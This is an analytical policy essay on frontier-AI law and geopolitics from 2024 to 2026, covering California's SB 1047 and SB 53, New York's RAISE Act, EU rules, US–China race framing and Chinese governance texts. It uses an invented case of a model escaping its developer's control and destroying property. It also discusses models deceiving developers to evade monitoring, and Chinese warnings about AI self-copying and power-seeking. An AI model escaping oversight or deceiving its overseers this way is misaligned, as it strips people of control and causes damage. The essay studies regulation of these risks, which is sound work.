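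The central term in Wiener's bill, SB 1047, was "critical harm". It covered weapons of mass destruction that caused mass casualties, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also covered harm on that scale by a model acting with limited human oversight, if a human who did the same thing would have committed a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Wiener avoided the question of whether a machine can intend anything, since a court would only have to imagine a human in its place. A final clause added other grave harms of comparable severity.

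Before training a model, the developer had to be able to shut it down promptly and have a written safety protocol explaining when it would do so. The developer had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. From 2026 it would also need a yearly outside audit and a statement of compliance signed by a senior executive. Operators of large computing clusters would have to check who their customers were and be able to cut them off.

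The company in the invented case would have had to report the escape to California's attorney general within 72 hours. The damage counts as critical harm because it exceeds $500 million and a person who did the same would be committing a crime. If the company had neglected its duties, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power, or $15 million, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. Damages could have been much higher. But the required shutdown covered only copies under the developer's control, so it would have helped only if somebody had used it before the model escaped.

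Senator Scott Wiener told reporters that this was a "reasonable, light-touch bill", according to Fortune (2024), and he had already changed it to meet some of the industry's objections. He argued in his office's press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that the companies themselves admitted the risks, that nobody could enforce their voluntary commitments, and that Congress was paralysed. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. One of its sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, warned that catastrophic threats might appear quickly, which was a reason not to wait for better evidence.

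Many technology companies fought the bill. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, mentions staunch resistance in Silicon Valley, including from OpenAI, to the form of liability the bill would impose on developers. Liability was especially awkward for companies that publish their model weights, because their duty of care would have extended to copies that other people had modified using up to 3 × 10^25 operations, even though the companies could not recall them.

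Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting. California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he did not want to hold back innovation without good reason.

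Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action", and accepted that California might have to act without Congress. But he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", and said SB 1047 lacked an analysis of how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

Newsom's complaint about size has some merit, but it is a reason to cover more models or to choose them differently, and his veto meant that the bill covered none. His complaint about settings suits ordinary harms, such as a biased hiring program, better than it suits loss of control. The model in the invented case might have been used only to answer customers' emails, but once it escaped, the danger would depend on what it could do and which systems it could reach. Wiener replied that Newsom was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.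 Newsom could consistently believe that the bill was strict about the wrong things, though that objection would have been more useful while legislators could still change the bill.

### What California passed instead

Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. The Center for AI Safety had noted in *AI Safety Newsletter #63* that the bill would make California the first US state to regulate catastrophic risk. In the full text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators express concern that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks through hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

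The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. A fall in share prices does not count. In the incident, the model must do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
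- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 has a separate category for evading control, which SB 1047 lacked. A lawyer using this category must show that the model escaped the control of the people in charge and that this could foreseeably lead to harm on the required scale, but need not show that the model did anything resembling a crime.

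Newsom had criticised SB 1047's threshold based on computing power, yet SB 53 uses the same one, 10^26 operations. It drops the earlier bill's $100 million training-cost threshold and reserves the heavier duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Newsom could fairly answer that a crude threshold does less damage in a law that mainly requires companies to disclose information.

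Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and use outside assessors. The framework must also cover a company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Developers must send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The state law plainly covers models that no customer has ever used, while the EU's law is less clear on this point. The state law also protects employees who assess these risks and report a serious danger.

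SB 53 does not require outside audits or forbid companies from releasing dangerous models. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that an earlier draft would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but would not have required them to keep that ability. The final law omits this disclosure requirement.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In the invented case, the company might not have to report anything. The law counts loss of control, or the theft or escape of model weights, as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the $700 million in damage is below the $1 billion threshold. The attorney general might argue that a catastrophic risk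 had come about anyway because the escape could easily have done more damage, but the company's reading, that it need not report, seems more natural.

The remaining clause requires a company to report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The clause would probably apply if the model in the invented case had lied about what it was doing, but if the model had simply found a gap in the controls, the company would not have to report it.

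The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. The company would face a penalty if it had broken its own framework or misled the public about the risks. The firms whose property the model destroyed could still sue under ordinary law, because SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place.

### New York follows California

New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that they amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amendments as a substantial overhaul that brought the act close to California's SB 53. The original act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million, but the final version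 adopts California's rule for which models are covered, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports and share one definition of catastrophic risk. New York differs by creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee the law and receive incident reports. According to the law firm Davis Polk, that office and the state's attorney general will both enforce the law. A specialised office may come to understand the companies better than an emergency service that also handles wildfires and earthquakes.

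The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so the company would have no obligations under it if the escape happened in December 2026. From January, the company would need to have published a framework in advance, but $700 million of damage would not count as a catastrophe in New York either. Both states legislated because Congress had not, and both laws would stop applying if federal efforts to override them succeeded.

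| | EU AI Act and Code | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | more than 10^25 | more than 10^26, costing over $100 million | more than 10^26 | more than 10^26 |
| Scale of harm in the main definition | no fixed amount | mass casualties or $500 million | over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | same as SB 53 |
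| Rule against releasing a model that is too dangerous | yes, for companies that follow the Code | yes | only if the company's own framework contains one | only if the company's own framework contains one |
| Escape with $700 million of damage | company must report | company would have had to report | company must probably report only if the model deceived it | below the threshold for a catastrophe |

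### Whether such laws suit a danger of extinction

Some critics say computing thresholds cover too few models, and others say too many. Newsom thought they miss small, dangerous models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter had assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. Both criticisms can be right, because computing power is only a rough guide to danger. If the company in the invented case had used better methods to build an equally dangerous model with only 5 × 10^25 operations, neither state law would have covered it.

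Officials can still check computing power in advance, so it works reasonably well for deciding who must file a report, where a mistake wastes some staff time. If a law banned training above a certain amount of computing power, the same mistake could stop a harmless project or allow a fatal one.

A threshold also needs regular correction. The Commission can change the EU's figure itself. SB 1047 would have let a state agency do the same by regulation, but under SB 53 only the legislature can change California's figure. The state's Department of Technology can recommend changes once a year, starting in January 2027.

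A more basic weakness of disclosure is that it makes people safer only if somebody reads the documents and can act on them, and neither state law lets an official halt a model because its framework is poor. The penalties do little to make up for this. A fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company subject to it, and no fine can deter a disaster if nobody would survive to collect it. SB 53 also sets the same maximum fine whether a company conceals a risk to 51 people or to everyone.

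The low thresholds are easier to defend. If a law applied only to risks of extinction, every company would deny that its models posed one, and no official could prove otherwise. A court can recognise an incident that kills 50 people. Precautions against such an incident should also help against worse ones, since a small loss of control and an irreversible one would both begin with a model getting past its overseers. This defence assumes that smaller incidents come first, which is reasonable if loss of control emerges gradually, as the Institute for Security and Technology expects. A sudden, irreversible escape would leave the authorities with no earlier incidents to learn from.

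California's legislators replied in SB 53 that the state has to gather evidence first. They wanted a "robust and transparent evidence environment", found that voluntary reporting by companies was inconsistent and sometimes insufficient, and accepted that more legislation might be necessary if models behind the frontier became dangerous. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. This is a better plan than Sunak's in 2023, because companies cannot refuse to supply the information. But like Sunak, the legislators did not say what evidence would lead them to pass a stricter law.

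They also made it unlikely that the most useful evidence would be reported. Under SB 53, an incident like the OpenAI break-in of summer 2026, which did limited immediate harm, can qualify for reporting only under the clause on deception, and the developer is the first to judge whether it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An escape that destroyed $700 million of property could be missing from the state's yearly report. Legislators could fix this with a small amendment requiring a report whenever a frontier model evades its developer's control outside a test, whatever the damage.

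## 2025: growth and rivalry take precedence

While legislators in California and New York were writing their laws, the national governments that had taken up the extinction warning in 2023 changed their priorities. Between January 2025 and February 2026, American, British and European leaders argued that their economies needed more AI and fewer obstacles to it. Trump's officials went furthest, arguing that regulation would make the United States lose to China.

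### From safety to opportunity

On January 20, 2025, his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which had imposed reporting duties on developers of the largest models. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Three days later, Trump signed a replacement order that committed the government to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order, because it had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

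Britain's Labour government had published its AI Opportunities Action Plan a week earlier. Its author, the investor Matt Clifford, had helped Sunak organise the Bletchley summit. Ministers accepted all 50 of his recommendations, many of which concerned computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. They estimated that the country could gain up to £47 billion a year if it fully embraced AI. They did not estimate how much a safety law for frontier developers would reduce that gain, and without that figure they could not show that such a law conflicted with growth. Clifford wanted the government to keep supporting AISI.

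At the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, Vice President JD Vance told other leaders that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (Mintz, 2025) lists his four priorities: making American AI the global standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias and helping workers. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said (The Washington Times, 2025). But he added that this did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", a qualification Hodges quotes with approval in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025).

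The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* also praised the speech, calling it a rejection of regulation based on the precautionary principle. Sunstein's case against that principle is that regulating a technology and leaving it alone both carry risks. Vance made the first half of that case when he warned that rules could kill an industry "just as it's taking off".

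More than 60 countries signed the summit's joint statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States did not, the Associated Press (2025) reported. Deseret News (2025), citing Reuters, attributed the refusal to Vance. Britain also declined, for nearly the opposite reason. Its government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did too little to address the harder questions of national security.

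Three days later, British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, in an announcement titled "Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change". The institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, and would no longer work on freedom of speech or on bias, which Sunak had included in its remit. It continued to work on loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on aligning AI systems with human intentions.

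Trump's officials set out their own programme that month in *America's AI Action Plan*, under the heading "Winning the Race". The plan's three pillars were innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy, according to SETA's *America's AI dominance race*. The officials proposed removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster and buying more AI for the Defense Department. They also called for research on controlling AI systems and for the government to test frontier models for national security risks. They therefore accepted that advanced AI could be dangerous, but placed no new duty on its developers.

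### The fight over state laws

Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. On May 22, 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules as part of a large budget bill. Supporters argued that the United States would otherwise lose an arms race to China (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Senator Ted Cruz said the country should beat China by innovating faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Google had asked for a federal override of state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI warned that a patchwork of rules could undermine American leadership.

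On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. In securitization theory's terms, the speakers had named a threat to the nation and proposed an exceptional measure, and their audience rejected the measure. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters of the moratorium voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. The vote also doesn't show that senators feared losing control of AI, since Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the effort to remove the moratorium, was mainly worried about losing state laws that protected children and musicians.

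On December 11, 2025, after another attempt to pass a federal override of state AI laws had failed, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered onerous. States that kept onerous laws could lose some federal broadband money. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so Trump also told his advisers to draft a bill that would override the states. Governor Hochul still signed New York's RAISE Act later that month.

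### Europe's simplification package

European leaders wanted growth too, but they already had an AI law to defend. In a September 2024 report for the European Commission, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had warned that Europe was falling behind in technology, partly because of its regulations. In the week of the Paris summit, the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. In April 2025 it published a plan to make Europe a global leader in AI.

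On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. It argued that companies could not comply cheaply while the technical standards they needed were unfinished, and that a wider simplification of digital rules would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The final version came into force in July 2026. Most of these duties now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products apply from August 2028.

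The duties for the most capable general-purpose models, including those on loss of control, stayed on schedule. People rejected by a biased hiring program will therefore wait longer for protection, while the rules against a danger that nobody has seen in its severe form are already enforceable. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that talk of existential risk pulls regulation towards hypothetical systems in this way. The package supports that argument better than the speeches of 2023 did, but does not prove it. The high-risk rules cover many more companies and depended on standards that were late, so the Commission had reasons to postpone them that were unrelated to extinction.

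### The summit in New Delhi

India hosted the fourth international AI summit in February 2026. Governments had started the series to coordinate their response to threats from advanced AI (Time, 2026), but they had since changed its theme from safety to action and then to impact. The seven pillars of the New Delhi Declaration include wider access to AI, economic growth, science and workers' skills, along with secure and trusted systems.

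The United States, China and Britain all endorsed the summit's declaration, according to *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026). *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (Daily Sabah, 2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations among the endorsers. A few days later, *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (Global Government Forum, 2026) counted 89 countries and the EU. None of them made a concrete commitment. The drafters also stressed respect for national sovereignty, according to Vikaspedia. This probably made the text easier for Washington to accept than the Paris statement.

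### The nation as the thing to be saved

American officials still talked about survival in 2025, but many now meant the survival of the country. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) described China and AI supremacy as merging into "one existential threat", a belief it attributed to both Trump and Biden. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had written in 2024 that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. Such claims make the nation, or an alliance of democracies, the referent object. They are unusual among securitizing claims because the exceptional measure is often to remove rules, whereas governments that declare an emergency usually ask for more power over companies.

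The idea of AI as a race with China predates Trump's second term. Transformer traces it to 2017, when China announced its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030. Biden's officials restricted exports of advanced chips in 2022 and privately told Axios that they had calculated every move to keep China from winning. Biden used the rivalry mainly to justify holding China back, while Trump used it to justify freeing American companies.

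In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) tagged passages by theme in 25 American texts, mostly from before this change. They distinguish language about threats, which identifies an enemy and justifies exceptional measures, from language about risks, which calls for precautions and routine management. In Biden's executive order, 20.3 percent of the tags concerned regulation and 1.6 percent militarization. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, the figures were 3.3 and 10.7 percent, and the report mentioned China 696 times. The study covers too few documents to show how common each kind of language was, but it suggests that the language of threats was well established in Washington's security institutions before Trump's officials made it central to AI policy.

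As an argument against regulation, race framing depends on several premises. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify the first four below, and the last two are close to premises that Abiri identifies:

- Developers can soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the best humans at every kind of intellectual work.
- Whoever controls AGI first gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else.
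- A hostile state with that advantage would threaten the nation's security and freedom.
- The hostile state is racing to build AGI, or soon will be.
- Safety rules slow the leading country enough to affect who wins.
- The danger of losing the race is greater than the danger that racing adds.

Some people who made the race argument did not accept all of its premises. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. Sacks defined winning as a world that "consolidates around the American tech stack", meaning its chips, models and software. If the United States lost that contest, its companies would lose customers and its armed forces might be weaker, but the country would survive. Without AGI, the case for racing rests on prosperity and military power, which officials would have to weigh against safety in the ordinary way.

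The idea of a decisive advantage is also doubtful. Abiri points out that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one in a popular ranking shrank from 9.3 to 1.7 percent between January 2024 and February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI. An article from the Lowy Institute adds that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either. The ranking is weak evidence, because it measures which chatbot answers people prefer, which has little bearing on military uses. A lead of a few months might also be enough if AI systems had begun to develop more capable successors largely by themselves (recursive self-improvement). Even then, losing the race need not mean conquest if, as the political scientist James Fearon argues, countermeasures could protect a rival's nuclear deterrent from a superintelligent attacker.

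### Whether the rival is racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the logic of racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. The middle column of the table gives their payoffs for one country, which they intend only as a ranking. The last column adds the risk of losing control, using invented figures. It assumes that each country that races increases the chance of a catastrophe by 8 percentage points, and that a catastrophe would reduce each country's payoff by 20 units, so each racer lowers both countries' expected payoffs by 0.08 × 20 = 1.6.

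| Who races | Payoff under race framing | Payoff with a danger of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country | 4 | 2.4 |
| Only the rival | 0 | −1.6 |
| Both countries | 2 | −1.2 |

Under race framing, the country should race whatever it expects its rival to do. If the danger of losing control is included, it should race if the rival races (−1.2 is better than −1.6) and hold back if the rival holds back (3 is better than 2.4). On these figures, racing is the better choice only if the rival is more than 60 percent likely to race. If each racer added 12 percentage points of risk instead of 8, holding back would be better whatever the rival did.

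Much therefore depends on what China is doing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argued that the race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he wrote, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). He found the stronger versions of the story almost only in the West, and he thinks the real race to AGI is between companies based mainly in the United States.

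He also argued that many who tell the story profit from it. An article in Transformer by one of his co-authors gives examples. OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. In 2017 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that the company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

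These examples are good reasons to check what companies say about China, but a company can also profit from a true claim. Abiri, who also opposes deregulation, sees a milder version of the same race thinking in Beijing, where officials dropped a general licensing requirement from their 2023 rules for generative AI. He warns that outsiders have to infer Chinese intentions from public statements because internal deliberations are opaque. Ó hÉigeartaigh's case is therefore stronger on China's declared policy than on what its leaders privately intend or would do if AGI seemed close.

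Talk of a race can also be self-fulfilling. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way. In the table, each American statement that makes China think the United States is more likely to race pushes China towards racing too.

### When the more careful country slows down

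The safety argument for staying ahead is better than any company's commercial one. If the more careful country slows down, a less careful one may take the lead and build the dangerous system first. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Congress in 2023 that a pause would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build up a lead and then spend part of it on safety. A lead of a year, unlike a lead of a month, would let a developer stop for six months to solve a safety problem and still be first.

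Two other points support the argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject racing but acknowledge that researchers may need the most capable systems to learn how to control them, so a slowdown could delay safety research too. Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that developing AGI faster could make relations between states more stable.

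This is a strong case against a long halt by one country alone, but a much weaker case for what Trump's officials did in 2025. A lead makes the world safer only if the leader is more careful than its rival and willing to give up some of the lead when a problem appears. A country that abandons its safety rules to stay ahead therefore loses part of the reason for wanting the lead. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration had shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

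A government could also protect its lead by slowing its rival. UnHerd (2025) described a split in Washington between officials who wanted to accelerate America and those who wanted to obstruct China, and noted that people tend to move towards obstruction as they worry more about AI itself. Yet Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) points out that Trump's administration decided to resume sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China at about the time it published the Action Plan. Sacks defended such sales by arguing that Chinese AI running on American chips was better than a Chinese chip industry. That may be sound commercial strategy, but a government that believed its survival depended on beating China to AGI would hardly sell China chips that would help build it.

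The argument from rivalry also depends on how much a rule would slow developers. Requiring a leading developer to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents is unlikely to delay it by months, so even someone who accepts the argument's other premises could support laws like California's. Licensing or a compulsory halt could change who wins the race, so the argument is stronger against those measures.

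Even then, officials would have to weigh the danger of losing the AI race against the danger of winning it carelessly. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, warn that reasoning like the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could lead a government to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. An official responsible only for their own country might think that risk worth taking, but people in every other country would share it without having agreed to it.

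### Secrecy, emergency powers and concentrated control

Critics worry about any security framing of AI, including one meant to protect humanity. Secrecy is the most immediate danger. Rendall and colleagues expect that a race would make governments and companies more secretive, making it harder for the public to debate the risks and for rivals to cooperate on safety research. Some secrecy is justified, since publishing how a model helps to make a weapon would also help anyone who wants to build one. A regulator can receive such details in confidence, as California's Office of Emergency Services does with companies' summaries of internal risks. But outside scientists then cannot check the claims, and a government that wants exceptional powers has a reason to keep weak evidence secret.

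Emergency powers are another concern. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite the securitization theorist Ole Wæver's warning that states may exploit security claims to expand their power. At the extreme, a government might introduce mass surveillance to find people developing dangerous technology. Ackerman proposed that emergency powers of any kind should lapse quickly unless ever larger majorities of the legislature voted to renew them. That would work better for a temporary order to shut down a dangerous system than for controls on frontier training, which might have to last for decades.

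Governments can require many precautions without declaring an emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that drug companies and aircraft makers already have to report test results, and that nobody had to declare a threat to survival first. They think governments would probably need securitization to register and control every model above a certain capability. A government that wants only reports and tests can argue for them as ordinary safety policy and avoid the dangers of security language, though legislators may then be less willing to act quickly.

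The last danger is that too few people will control AI. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended building AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could keep out a foreign dictator but could also empower one at home. Defenders of state control can reply that a handful of companies already hold most of this power, and that voters can at least remove a government. That reply is persuasive only while courts, legislators and voters can still overrule whoever controls the system. An international monopoly like the one Baruch proposed would raise the same problem on a larger scale.

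National security measures can still protect people in other countries. In one example from Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, the United States requires AI companies to protect their model weights so that China cannot copy them, which would also keep the weights from terrorists and slow the spread of dangerous models. In another, a state that fears biological weapons requires safeguards that make everyone safer. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the effect of securitization depends less on whom a government says it is protecting than on how it describes the threat and which measures it adopts. A government worried about China could choose stronger protection of model weights or weaker safety rules, and only the first would also help against loss of control.

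## China's position, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, Chinese officials have repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control, while also trying to spread it through the whole economy. The Communist Party holds both positions under a doctrine it calls "coordinating development and security." Americans who argue for racing China on AI, however, assume that its government puts winning first.

### One doctrine for growth and control

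The doctrine of pursuing development and security together heads a chapter of the five-year plan that China adopted in 2021, and it applies to food, energy and finance as well as technology. President Xi Jinping argues that a country needs security to develop and development to stay secure. By this reasoning, China would be insecure if it fell behind in AI or if its AI systems did serious harm. An official can therefore cite the doctrine both to subsidise a data centre and to order a chatbot off the market.

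An official using cost-benefit analysis could work out how much growth to give up for a given reduction in risk. The Chinese doctrine includes no such rule, so party leaders settle each conflict between growth and safety as it comes up. The doctrine is compatible with strict limits on frontier models and with no limits at all.

Translation hides some of the ambiguity. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an official who promises AI *anquan* may be thinking of a malfunctioning model, a foreign hacker or a political threat to the Party. *Kekong*, "controllable", can describe a system that people can stop, but officials also use it for technology that foreign suppliers cannot cut off.

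### From the 2023 initiative to the law of 2026

China's first binding rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and not produce content that incites people to overthrow the state. Those whose services could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public.

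Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a forum for countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. It asks developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control, and proposes testing systems according to their level of risk. It also states that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral coercion to disrupt supply chains, a clear reference to American limits on chip exports. Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration.

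The clearest Chinese description of loss of control comes from version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2024. The committee warned that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. It listed this danger among ethical risks, after long passages on faulty data, cyberattacks and misinformation.

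Xi discussed AI with the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, on April 25, 2025. He told its members that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks, and called for faster work on laws, risk warnings and emergency response so that AI would be safe, reliable and controllable. He also urged the country to master advanced chips and basic software by its own efforts.

Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its own AI plan. The Chinese plan covers safety testing and sharing information about threats, but also computing power, data, energy use and help for poorer countries. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai. Chinese officials described the organization's work as practical cooperation, narrowing the gap between rich and poor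 countries, and coordinating rules. Unlike the international atomic authority that Bernard Baruch proposed in 1946, it would not own, license or inspect anything.

In August 2025 the government set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027. Three weeks later the standards committee published version 2.0 of its framework, which made preventing loss of control one of the governing principles. The committee called for strict measures against uncontrolled risks that could threaten human survival and development. This is survival framing, with humanity as the thing to be protected, but it appears in a technical guide that companies do not have to follow.

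An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect on January 1, 2026 added an article on AI. The article commits the state both to support research on algorithms, training data and computing power and to strengthen ethical rules, risk assessment and supervision. It does not specifically require developers to keep their models under control. China had no general AI law at the time.

| Text | In force or published | Must developers obey it? |
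|---|---|---|
| Rules for generative AI services | August 2023 | yes, if they serve the public in China |
| Global AI Governance Initiative | October 2023 | no, it is a diplomatic proposal |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | September 2024 | no, it is technical guidance |
| Xi's remarks to the Politburo | April 2025 | no, though officials must act on them |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan | July 2025 | no, it is a diplomatic proposal |
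| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | no, it is technical guidance |
| AI article of the Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | it is law, but mainly directs the state |

Only China's non-binding texts mention loss of control. The committee's guidance for generative AI services, issued in February 2024, also treats loss of control less strictly than other risks. It tells providers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, mostly about political content, discrimination and people's rights, and sets pass rates for the answers. It only asks providers to be cautious about models that might deceive people or copy themselves.

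Suppose the company in the earlier hypothetical, whose model escaped and destroyed $700 million of property, were Chinese. China's rules for generative AI would not have applied if the model had never been offered to the public. The firms whose computers it broke into would probably have had to notify the authorities within hours, because China has required fast reports of serious cybersecurity incidents since November 2025. That deadline is shorter than any in California's law, but the duty to report depends on damage to networks, so it would not cover a model that escaped its overseers' control without causing such damage.

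### The Washington summit

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, during the first visit to China by an American president in nine years. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* pointed out that neither government mentioned competition over technology in its official account. An assessment from Fudan University (2026) was more positive, crediting the meeting with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks.

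By September the subject was on the official agenda. The weekend before Xi's state visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials for what Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) called the two countries' first dialogue on AI under the mechanism they use for trade. Diplomats from both countries had discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. According to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), Bessent wanted a hotline and a shared understanding of the main dangers, including AI agents that escape control.

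At the White House on September 24, Xi said the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to develop AI for good and to ensure its development was "always under human control". Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. The newspaper described the summit as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Earlier that month in Ireland, Trump had told reporters that "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

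Xi and Trump agreed to keep talking, but Xi did not propose a specific limit in those remarks and Trump did not accept one. The Chinese foreign ministry's official list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh. It announces a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents.

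The White House announced the same agreement as a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's new name for AI, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese ministry's English list uses "AI" throughout. Beijing may have accepted the name only out of politeness to Trump, without adopting it in its own documents, but the difference could cause confusion. A promise to keep superintelligence under human control would ordinarily concern systems far beyond human ability, but in the White House's usage it would also cover a chatbot.

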